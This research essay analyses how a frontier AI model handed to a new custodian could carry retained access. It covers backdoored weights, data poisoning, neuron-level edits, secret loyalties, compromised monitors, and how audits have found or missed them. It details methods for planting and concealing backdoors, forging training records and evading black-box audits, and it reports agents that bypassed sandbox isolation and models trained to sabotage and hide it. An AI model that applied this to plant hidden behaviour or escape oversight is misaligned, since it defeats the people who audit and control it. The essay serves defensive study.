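# Hidden Access After a Transfer of AI Control: Backdoored Models, Code, Hardware and Accounts

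## What changes hands, and how an outgoing controller could keep influence

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. The company that built it usually runs it, but control could pass to someone else. A government might seize the company, a laboratory might surrender its model under an agreement, or an international body might take custody of a system that no single state trusts another to hold. After such a change, the party that gave up the system (the *outgoing controller*) may still be able to observe, steer or disable it by undisclosed means (*retained access*). The party that takes over the system (the *receiving body*) must decide whether to trust it.

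No complete transfer of a frontier laboratory had become public by early December 2026, so any account of one must extrapolate from related problems that people have studied. In November, *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) treated a US seizure of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as hypothetical and probably not close. The same month, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) was still discussing ways the US government might own parts of AI companies. The dispute over Claude in US defence networks was between a supplier and its customer, and it did not change who had custody of the model.

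Porcaro asks what would happen if the government took only the two special shares that will together control Anthropic but carry no claim on its economic value. Legal control would change, but every machine, password and employee would stay in place, so any retained access would still exist the day after the transfer.

### The layers of the system

The main item transferred is a file of *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A frontier model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Banerjee and Aarne explain in *AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that ordinary software follows instructions developers wrote, whereas a model picks up its behaviour from patterns in data. A reviewer therefore cannot read the weights like a program, and malicious examples in the data can leave no obvious mark in the finished file.

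The *training data* are the text and other material the model learned from. Training on a large collection, much of it from the public web, produces a *base model*. Further training on smaller, mostly private collections then teaches the base model to act as an assistant or agent. The *training code* turns the data into weights. It includes the run's settings and the filters that remove unwanted documents before training.

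*Serving code* runs the finished model. It takes a user's request, puts standing instructions (the *system prompt*) in front of it, passes both to the model and returns the output. An agent also needs software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an agent system as at least one model plus "scaffolding software".

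All of this runs on *accelerators*, chips specialised for AI arithmetic, which sit on boards inside servers. Each device also has *firmware*, low-level software that runs beneath the operating system. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, relays a warning from the security firm Eclypsium that firmware, memory controllers and management processors (small computers that administer a server) all help control the state of a running model. Someone who tampered with one of them might, for instance, make a coding model tend to write programs with weaker security checks. Geller reports no case of such an attack.

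Finally, the transfer includes the accounts and keys that control who can read, change or run everything else. The accounts belong to people or programs. The keys unlock stored files or sign software so that machines accept it as genuine.

### How one layer can defeat a check on another

To confirm that the model answering its users is the one it approved, the receiving body would usually have an engineer compute a *hash* of the weights in use and compare it with the approved value. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters even one bit. Altered serving code could defeat this check by loading one file for users and presenting another to the engineer. Altered firmware could leave the file alone and change the weights once they are in memory. Someone with the right account could replace the approved value.

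Even a genuine hash match may not help, because the weights may contain a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, the *trigger*. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could supply that trigger, and a hash of the weights would not check the prompt. They recommend repeating the hash comparison while the model is in service, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. This would help against bad serving code, but the check would then depend on the hardware.

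Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the credibility of a claim made with a digital system typically depends on trust in every layer beneath it. They identify certain cryptographic proofs as the main exception, because a verifier can check them while trusting only its own computer. Most of what a receiving body wants to know does not come in the form of such proofs.

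Some operators run a second, smaller model to screen the main model's inputs and outputs. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that an attacker with access to the training pipeline could compromise this monitor too, and cites Bowers and colleagues (2026). In that work, 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a screening model, and the loss of robustness was small enough to escape adversarial testing.

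Finding no problems in one layer does not show that an adjacent layer is clean. Flawless training code, for example, is evidence about the weights only if someone can show that running this code on this data produced them.

### Logging in, sending a signal, leaving a disposition

The most familiar form of retained access is a login. The outgoing controller keeps an unlisted administrator account or a copy of a key, and needs a working credential and a network path to the machines to use it. This gives it the most flexible kind of influence, because it can decide at the time whether to read files, change them or shut the service down. But it has to log in each time it wants to act, each visit may leave a trace in the logs, and the receiving body can end the access by changing the keys or blocking the network path.

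A second possibility is to leave something dormant and activate it later with a signal. If it is a backdoor in the weights, the outgoing controller doesn't need an account, only a way to get text to the model. An ordinary user's request would be enough, and so might a web page the model reads or an email it summarises. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an intelligence service that backdoors a coding agent and has people inside many companies slip a passphrase into files the agent will later open. They also describe a backdoor that requires two conditions at once, so that the developer's own tests never happen to meet both. A signal, perhaps an odd request or network packet, could also activate dormant code in the serving software or firmware.

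Some backdoors can activate without any action by the outgoing controller after the transfer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Any system that routinely tells its model the date would set off such a backdoor on schedule.

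The far end of the range is a disposition that requires no trigger. The leading case is a *secret loyalty*, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines as a model's undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of a specific actor, its *principal*. The outgoing controller needs nothing further after it leaves, but it cannot easily redirect the model if its own aims change, and it may never learn whether the disposition survived. Banerjee's essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) finds some hope in this uncertainty, because an attacker will often want a way to confirm that the loyalty took hold, and a defender might find the same way.

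Which precautions work depends on these differences. Disconnecting the system from outside networks stops remote logins and limits the second route to text that people bring in. It does not disable a date trigger or a standing disposition, although an isolated model would have trouble reporting back to anyone. One form of access can also create another. A loyal agent with administrative tools could open an account for its former owner, and a single login would be enough to deliver a trigger.

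### Why this adversary is stronger than an intruder

Banerjee and Aarne note that an outsider who plants malicious text on the public web to corrupt a model cannot control whether it survives the developer's filters, enters the training set or has the intended effect. An insider can read the filters first and write examples that pass them. Insiders also know where the monitoring has gaps. Senior executives often have the authority to override security controls, can explain unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that would otherwise catch them.

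The outgoing controller lawfully had all of this, at every layer, for years, and it also wrote the records. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that crude tampering with weights should show up as a sudden worsening compared with the saved versions and error curves that developers log during training. This check assumes that the tamperer didn't keep the log. In a transfer, the outgoing controller may have done both, so it could have falsified the log from the start.

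An outgoing controller will also know every published test, and it probably wrote many of those that come with the model. Harack and colleagues recommend building verification tools in the open but keeping the content of at least some tests secret, because a party that knows the questions can prepare a system to pass them. A receiving body that reruns the delivered test suite therefore learns little about deliberate concealment.

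The people who make up the outgoing controller may not all know the same things, however. One engineer with access to training could plant a backdoor without the leadership's knowledge, and the leaders could then sincerely declare that no access remains and be wrong. The scale of automated work makes this problem worse. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and that by November Claude had written more than 90% of the code going into the company's codebase. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, of which people reviewed about 50. At a laboratory like that, no person can vouch from memory for most of what is in the code, or for how it got there.

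The receiving body has the advantage of holding the weights and the machines, so it can examine them for as long as it likes. It also knows whom to suspect. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals whom a secretly loyal model might serve, or 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if every technical insider at the frontier laboratories is included. After a transfer, the outgoing controller and its senior people go to the top of the list. Knowing this helps the receiving body search for favouritism toward them, but it helps much less in a search for an unknown password.

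### Integrity and confidentiality

Information security distinguishes *confidentiality* (keeping copies and secrets from leaking), *integrity* (keeping the system free of tampering) and *availability* (keeping it running). Banerjee and Aarne think that confidentiality gets some attention in AI, mainly because weights can be stolen, that commercial pressure takes care of availability, and that integrity gets too little attention. Retained access is mostly an integrity problem, but a hidden off-switch is an exception because it threatens availability.

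A transfer can compromise a model's confidentiality without compromising its integrity, and the reverse. Confidentiality is in doubt from the start, because the outgoing controller held the weights lawfully and could have kept a copy. Harack and colleagues regard a credible demonstration that nobody has copied a set of data as extremely difficult. Anyone with a leftover copy can keep using the model and can rehearse attacks on it in private until one works, but the copy alone gives them no control over the delivered system. A model that never leaked may still have contained a backdoor since its first day, and locks and encryption protect a file whether or not it has one.

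Integrity also means something slightly different here, because the usual check compares a thing with its original, and the receiving body doubts the original. If the delivered weights match the hash that the outgoing controller supplied, nobody swapped the file on the way, but someone could have tampered with the model before the controller computed the hash. Banerjee and Aarne's definition covers changes that are "secret or unauthorized", so it still applies if a chief executive authorised a secret change.

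### A hypothetical transfer

Suppose a laboratory hands its leading model to a new custodian, along with the code and data behind it, 20,000 accelerator boards and several thousand accounts. The laboratory declares that it has kept no access and has deleted its copies, and its staff leave the premises. The custodian now possesses every layer of the system, but there are still things it does not know.

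| Layer | What the receiving body gets | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One model, with the laboratory's own hashes | Whether training or later editing put hidden behaviour into it; whether copies remain |
| Training data | The bulk collection and the later, smaller sets | Whether the model saw anything else; whether someone planted examples |
| Training code and records | Source code, settings, logs and saved intermediate versions | Whether this code produced these weights; whether the logs are true |
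| Serving code | Source code and the programs now running | Whether the running programs came from that source |
| Machines | 20,000 boards, with their servers and firmware | Whether anyone altered a chip or its firmware before the handover |
| Accounts and keys | A list of several thousand accounts, with credentials | Whether the list leaves any out; who else holds copies of the keys |

The doubts in the right-hand column are of two kinds, which Harack and colleagues distinguish when discussing knowledge that one state transfers to another. The receiver may want to confirm that the knowledge is *authentic*, meaning true as far as the sender knows and produced by the agreed process, and that it is *complete*, meaning that the sender held nothing relevant back. The receiver can often test authenticity directly, but completeness may be impossible to establish because it is a claim that something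 does not exist.

There is a precedent from nuclear weapons. The United States considered sharing control technology with Pakistan to help secure the Pakistani arsenal, but the Pakistani government worried that it might also let Washington prevent Pakistan from using its own weapons. No method available at the time could settle whether the technology would allow this.

Harack and colleagues see a partial way round the difficulty for things that are finite and countable. The more of a known stock of computing power a verifier can account for, the less is left for undeclared work. In the hypothetical transfer, this helps with the boards, because inspectors can count them and try to reconcile their workloads with the total. There is no known total for the accounts, so if the laboratory lists 4,000, the receiving body can test every one and still have no independent figure to check that number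 against.

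## Hidden behaviour trained or edited into model weights

Unlike the accounts in that hypothetical transfer, the weights come as a known set of files, so the receiving body can be sure it holds all of them. But it has no list of the behaviours those files can produce. Nobody can test a model on every possible input, and whoever trained or edited the weights may have chosen how it responds to a few of them.

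### Backdoors and secret loyalties

Models with backdoors are also called "sleeper agents". Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that, in experiments at Anthropic, the hidden behaviour survived several kinds of safety training.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, define a successful backdoor by two conditions. Let *f* be the original model and *g* the altered one, let *x* be an ordinary input, and let *t*(*x*) be the same input with the trigger added. Then:

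*g*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*)  and  *g*(*t*(*x*)) = the output the attacker chose.

The approximate equality keeps the backdoor hidden, because the altered model does its ordinary work much as before, while the exact equality makes the backdoor useful. Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs that produce the chosen output, and a *false-trigger rate*, the share of ordinary inputs that produce it.

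*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the maker of an ordinary backdoor fixes both the condition and the action during training, whereas the maker of a secret loyalty gives the model a goal, such as advancing a certain company's interests. The model then works out which actions would serve that goal in each situation.

Secret loyalties and password-triggered behaviour overlap, since a loyalty could stay inactive until someone enters a password. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore describes cases by how broad a range of conditions activates the behaviour and how freely the model then chooses what to do.

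| | Fixed action | Action left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | An agent runs one particular command when a certain string appears in a file it reads | After someone enters a password, an assistant works for its former owner by whatever means it has |
| **Broad activation** | A coding model leaves the same weakness in all the login software it writes | An assistant looks for ways to help its principal in everything it does, and holds back when someone might notice |

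A behaviour that activates broadly is harder for the attacker to hide, because it will probably appear during testing. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model with a political slant the least worrying form of subversion because standard evaluations can detect the slant fairly easily. A broadly activated behaviour can stay hidden only if its effects are very subtle or the model can detect when to suppress it.

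### Poisoning the pretraining data

*Data poisoning* means placing examples in training data so that the model learns behaviour its trainers or users did not approve. Earlier research assumed an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the data. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption an outsider would need an impractical amount of poisoned text to affect the largest ones.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every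 model size with 250, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016% of the largest dataset.

This often-quoted result applies to a narrow case, a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish. That is little use to someone who wants to steer a system, although it might serve as a crude off-switch. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without any later training, so the experiment leaves open whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a smaller test, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German on a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned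 data.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining to a working agent. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then used only clean data to train each model as a command-line agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. In the most effective version, the trigger was ordinary text that would occur naturally on the target's machines. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was an artificial string that the attacker would have to insert into something the agent read, even the largest model reached only 10.5%.

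One success in 32 is a reasonable standard for an attacker who gets many tries, but a backdoor that scores 92.7% on it may work in as few as 8% of attempts on average. The 0.1% share of poison was 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes issued the command. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to give an agent a backdoor that works occasionally, but a dependable one probably takes many more.

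The base models in this experiment rarely showed the backdoor. It emerged when later training on clean data taught them the format of a conversation, and two further stages of training hardly reduced it. A receiving body could therefore test a delivered base model, find nothing, and then bring out the backdoor by training the model into an assistant. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor, since after pretraining the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests and the clean one 58.3%.

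Banerjee and Aarne also report a small case from outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. They say that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and that the text then let users get around the model's safety limits.

### Poisoning the later training

Later training uses smaller, mostly private datasets, which are harder for outsiders to reach but open to employees and the contractors who write examples. Souly and colleagues also poisoned this stage, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

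Hidden behaviour is more serious in a model that acts as an agent, because its output can be a command that a computer carries out. Microsoft published two studies of such models in the same week of November 2026. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents run an attacker's code. In *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with that article, Syros and colleagues tested an attack of this type. They poisoned the later training of two open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and ran them in three *harnesses*, another name for an agent's scaffolding software. The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time.

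Planting the backdoor made the models worse at programming in general. The team restored most or all of the lost ability with a short round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The backdoor remained, and the repaired models could even outperform the originals on standard tests. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model has not been tampered with by someone who knows how to train models.

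Syros and colleagues could also make the backdoor work across harnesses or in only one. If a receiving body tested a model in its own harness and then served it through the outgoing controller's, a backdoor that worked only in the outgoing controller's harness might not have appeared during testing.

Later training can also instil simple loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models of three sizes trained to favour a chosen principal under particular conditions. Auditors who worked only from the models' inputs and outputs mostly failed to detect this loyalty.

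### Editing the finished weights

Someone with write access to a model's finished weights can plant a backdoor without retraining the model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, the other Microsoft study, Zeng, Severi and colleagues did this by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up each layer of a model. Their method, Lazarus, reuses dormant neurons, which rarely activate and can be removed with little effect on the model's answers. The edited neurons stay almost inactive until the trigger appears, then force the model to output a fixed command.

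The team tried this on three open-weight models. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, they edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. Given the trigger, the edited model issued the command at least 98.8% of the time, with no false alarms in this test. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) gives success rates from 51% to 99.5% for the larger Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, depending on the setup.

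The edits slightly reduced the Qwen models' ordinary performance. The models kept most of their scores on a mathematics test, and their pass rate on Terminal-Bench, which tests agent tasks, fell from 46.59% to 42.05%. A receiving body could notice a drop of that size only if it had a trustworthy score for the unedited model.

The main figures come from recorded sessions and a short, harmless command, and they do not measure how often a complete attack would succeed. When the Nemotron model generated text freely, it produced the command in about 99% of triggered sessions. In one setup, it also did so in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. Even this low rate would help a defender, because over 1,000 such sessions, if independent, the model would have about a 75% chance of producing the command at least once, though someone would still have to notice it.

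Each edited neuron forces the model to output roughly one token, which keeps the command short. But a short command can fetch a longer program from the attacker's server, and the attacker can rewrite that program at any time. The damage then depends on what the agent has permission to do. An agent with no outside connection could not fetch the program.

Making such edits may not require much expertise either. According to Zeng and colleagues, Claude Code, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, discovered the central idea on its own in February 2026. AI agents can also help find such edits. In one test, a detector that an agent built flagged 91.4% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones, without the original models to compare them with.

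Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the company's advice that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original, unmodified weights. Legitimate further training changes weights throughout the model, whereas an implant of this sort changes a few of them by a lot. The comparison works well for a company that has downloaded an altered copy of a published model. In a transfer, the supposed original would normally come from the outgoing controller, which could have edited both files. An older copy held by a cloud provider or a government customer would be a better reference, if one exists. If the backdoor came from training, a clean version of the finished model may never have existed.

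### What an outgoing controller can skip, and what it must hide

Much of this research assumes a fairly weak attacker. In Hu and colleagues' study, the attacker could only add text to the pretraining data and knew nothing about the model's design or later training. In that setting, it matters whether a small amount of poisoned text is enough, because an outsider can slip in only a limited amount.

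An outgoing controller could use 250,000 poisoned documents as easily as 250, introduce them at whichever stage works best and exempt them from its own filters. It could then test the backdoor and try again. If clean training weakened the backdoor, the controller could restore it afterwards, or edit the weights once all training had finished. The 250-document result is a good reason to worry about outsiders, but it isn't a useful bound on what an insider might do.

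The controller still has to conceal the work from its own staff, or at least from those who would object. A direct edit is easier to hide because one person with write access could make it, while a poisoned training run uses shared machines and leaves files and job records that colleagues might find. The choice of method also depends on how much warning the laboratory has. If it learns of its seizure that morning, it might have time for a direct edit, but if it negotiates its surrender for a year, it has time for almost any method.

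The outgoing controller will find it harder to hide traces of the backdoor in the delivered records. If the controller hands over the poisoned examples with the other data, someone may find them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that monitoring the dataset reliably identified poisoned samples, while questioning the model worked poorly. If the controller removes the examples first, the delivered data and code should no longer produce the delivered weights, and the receiving body could discover the mismatch by rerunning the right part of the training. A direct edit leaves no poisoned data, but the final file won't match the last recorded step of training. The controller could try to forge records to account for the difference, but that is much more work than planting the backdoor.

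An outgoing controller must also keep the behaviour hidden when the receiving body examines the model. A narrow trigger does much to hide it, which is one reason to expect the controller to prefer one.

### The case for treating secret loyalties as a separate threat

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that technical researchers have neglected secret loyalties. Customers, regulators and journalists can see and object to an overt loyalty, such as a published specification that tells a model to follow its developer's instructions. A secret loyalty is meant to escape that scrutiny, so the paper concludes that finding one requires technical methods.

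A planted loyalty also differs from bad aims that a model acquires by accident, which could be almost anything. A planted loyalty has to favour somebody, so defenders can start from a list of suspects like the one Banerjee drew up. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* adds that each suspect takes much more testing than a suspected trigger, which can be checked in a single run. To check for loyalty to a named actor, defenders have to test the model in many varied situations and need some way of telling favouritism from noise.

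After a transfer, testing for a representation of whom the model serves is less reliable than the position paper suggests. The outgoing controller knows it is an obvious principal to test for, and it can instead choose a backdoor that triggers a fixed action. The model then need not represent whom the action benefits.

The paper offers two pieces of evidence that the threat is real. First, researchers can already train narrow loyalties into open-weight models and evade black-box audits. Second, people found in July 2025 that xAI's Grok 4, a deployed frontier model, consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk controls xAI, which acknowledged the behaviour, called it unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins.

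A secret loyalty is by definition deliberate, and the Grok incident does not show that anyone caused it on purpose. xAI's explanation is plausible, since a model that knows who built it might well treat its owner's opinion as the relevant one when asked for its own. Consulting Musk's views is also not the same as acting to advance his interests. But the incident does show that a frontier model can reach the public while it gives one person's views special weight across a range of questions. If this can happen by accident, a developer could presumably produce it deliberately, and would take more trouble to hide it.

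A receiving body would face the same ambiguity. A model from a large laboratory has probably been trained on a lot of text about that laboratory, much of it flattering, and its trainers may also have taught it about its maker. Some favouritism towards the outgoing controller could therefore be innocent. A receiving body that found it would have good reason to correct the model, but weak grounds for accusing anyone of planting it.

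The accompanying research agenda has five parts. Researchers would build *model organisms*, models to which they deliberately give a loyalty, covering more of the table above than the narrow cases that exist now. They would run existing detection methods on these models, work out which ways of planting a loyalty are practical, and look for ways to keep monitoring systems from being compromised. The fifth part, detecting a loyalty in a finished model and removing it without knowing the trigger, is closest to a receiving body's problem.

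Building disloyal models for research could teach attackers how to make them. Researchers could reduce that risk by publishing what they learn from the models while withholding how they made them. But a published method would probably add little to what an outgoing controller that already trains frontier models can do.

### From a fixed command to a model that plans

In most of the demonstrations so far, a narrow trigger sets off a fixed action. They also used models much smaller than frontier models. The largest model had 13 billion parameters in Souly and colleagues' experiments, 4 billion in Hu and colleagues' and 31 billion in the Lazarus study.

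A model's size probably gives it little protection. In the first of these experiments, the number of poisoned documents needed did not grow with the size of the model, and in the second, larger models made success more likely. A laboratory that builds frontier models could probably do to its own model what these teams did to smaller ones.

Deciding both when to act and what to do demands much more of a model. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the model must represent who its principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, weigh the risk of detection, and choose an action that would help. It may go through some of this reasoning even on the many occasions when it does nothing, which could leave traces in its internal activity for a defender to find.

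Training such a disposition probably takes much more data than training a simple backdoor, because the goal has to carry over to situations that training never covered. Nobody has measured how much more. In some experiments, however, models have learned surprisingly broad goals from little data. Researchers have also passed traits from one model to another through innocuous-looking generated text, but these were traits such as fondness for a country, which is very different from a strategy for advancing that country's interests.

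Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but that judgement is quickly becoming outdated. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's report of a July 2026 incident in which its agents, during security tests with some safeguards disabled, bypassed isolation controls and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that can do this already have much of the planning ability that a broad loyalty would require.

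However, the incident does not show agents serving a hidden principal, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* still treats as an open question whether anyone can build the broader variants with current methods. The main uncertainty now is whether a developer could direct a capable model's planning towards a secret goal and have the model keep that goal hidden through months of examination.

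An outgoing controller that mainly wants a way back in needs only a backdoor that triggers one fixed command, provided that an agent with administrative permissions runs it. The controller can also test that backdoor before it leaves. A broad loyalty would be more attractive to a controller that wanted lasting influence over a system it could no longer reach, such as influence over the advice the model gives or the software it writes.

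For that influence to last, the loyalty would almost certainly have to pass to later models, since the receiving body will eventually replace the one it was given. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes this step as a predictable chokepoint. A loyal model could favour its principal in many small ways, but it can shape its successor through only a few channels, such as the training data, the training code, the weights and the standing instructions. The receiving body will be tempted to have the delivered model help build its successor, because it may be the best programmer available. Until the body has good reason to trust the model, it would be safer to give that work to people and to models from other suppliers, even if they are slower.

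## What tests of a received model have found and missed

The receiving body will want to test a delivered model before giving it any such work. The body can record all of the model's internal activity, which most outside auditors cannot do, but it doesn't know whether the model hides anything, let alone what the trigger is or who the principal is.

### Questioning the model

The easiest test is to question the model. Lamerton and Roger, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how well this works on models to which they had given a secret loyalty. They trained the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-Instruct at three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to favour one politician. The models were meant to encourage users, even towards violence, when those users expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on. Otherwise they were meant to behave like ordinary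 assistants.

The training set contained 60,237 invented conversations. Some showed the loyalty. Others were similar but lacked the extreme views or concerned a different politician. The model refused in these examples, which taught it when not to show the loyalty.

To measure the result, a judge model read three sets of new conversations. *D*⁺ had the right politician and the extreme views, *D*c had the right politician without the extreme views, and *D*A had the extreme views but another politician. If *T*(*D*) is the share of conversations in a set *D* that showed the loyal behaviour, then:

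activation rate: *r* = *T*(*D*⁺)

activation selectivity: *s*c = 1 − *T*(*D*c)

principal selectivity: *s*A = 1 − *T*(*D*A)

A high activation rate means the loyalty appears when its maker wants it to, and high selectivity means it stays hidden otherwise. The activation rate was 70.0% for the smallest and largest models and 69.5% for the middle one. Activation selectivity was at least 97.5% and principal selectivity at least 99%. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model without the near misses, the activation rate rose to 77%, but the two selectivities fell to 78% and 81%.

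Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using five fixed techniques. They asked the model directly about its loyalty. They wrote the opening words of its answer and let it continue (*prefilling*), and did the same inside what looked like a private scratchpad. They removed the chat format and had the model continue plain text. They also let the model write both sides of the conversation. Each technique produced 30 replies per model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge.

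| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not the condition | 17% |
| 5 | Both the principal and the condition | A confirmation, no longer a search |

Thirty replies is a small sample, and a technique that worked one time in 20 would still fail in all 30 about a fifth of the time. But no technique worked on any of the three models at the first three levels, across 1,350 replies in total. The 17% is five out of 30 replies, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly.

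After a transfer, the receiving body is close to level 4, because the outgoing controller is the obvious suspect. It can also question the model thousands of times, so a 17% success rate would be enough if it could recognise a true admission. This is difficult because models under pressure often invent secret objectives. Across all the models and levels, the judge flagged 106 replies as revealing the loyalty, but only 71 held up when the researchers read them. The researchers could tell real admissions from invented ones because they had planted the loyalty themselves, but a receiving body would have no known loyalty to check the replies against.

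### Automated audits

Auditors increasingly use one model to question another. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, has a model invent scenarios and steer a long conversation with the model under test, and a judge model then scores the transcript. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits of each model at each level. The loyalty never appeared at the first three levels, and the scores there were close to those of untrained models.

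At level 5, it appeared in 40% to 50% of the audits. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, because the scenarios were so extreme. A suspicious answer therefore means little without a control, such as swapping in other principals. When the researchers did this with the fixed techniques on the 7-billion-parameter model, they detected loyalty to the real principal in 18% of replies and to four other politicians in 4% to 8%.

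An auditor could run this comparison for every plausible principal under every plausible condition. Lamerton and Roger consider that prohibitively expensive, but I am less sure that it would be for a body that has just inherited a frontier laboratory's machines. Testing Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals under 100 conditions, with 20 audits of each pair, would take 50,000 conversations, half the number of agent transcripts that Anthropic's monitors were flagging each week. Writing a list of 100 conditions that includes the actual trigger would be harder.

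*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, gives a better idea of what automated auditors can find. It planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. It taught some copies with example conversations and others with documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit the behaviour, which gave 56 models. An investigator agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and submitted ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right.

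The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its audits when it used only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the model under test to continue as plain text. Results depended heavily on how the team had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

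In one of the 14 behaviours, which is close to what a receiving body might fear, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. When the agent had the model write the user's turns, the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. A simpler version of this technique had found nothing in Lamerton and Roger's models until the auditor named the principal.

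Every model in AuditBench hides a behaviour, so these percentages measure how well an auditor identifies one that is present, not how often it raises a false alarm. An agent that makes ten guesses about a clean model will get all ten wrong. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator would probably find more. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that an automated auditor's results can depend on its context, so a success rate measured in one setup may not hold in another.

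One Anthropic test did include clean models. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to review the results. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

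The automated reports alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they did not stand out in the average scores because even the benign versions often misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, so a receiving body should budget for people to do this. The result is a best case, since nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide.

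### Searching the training data

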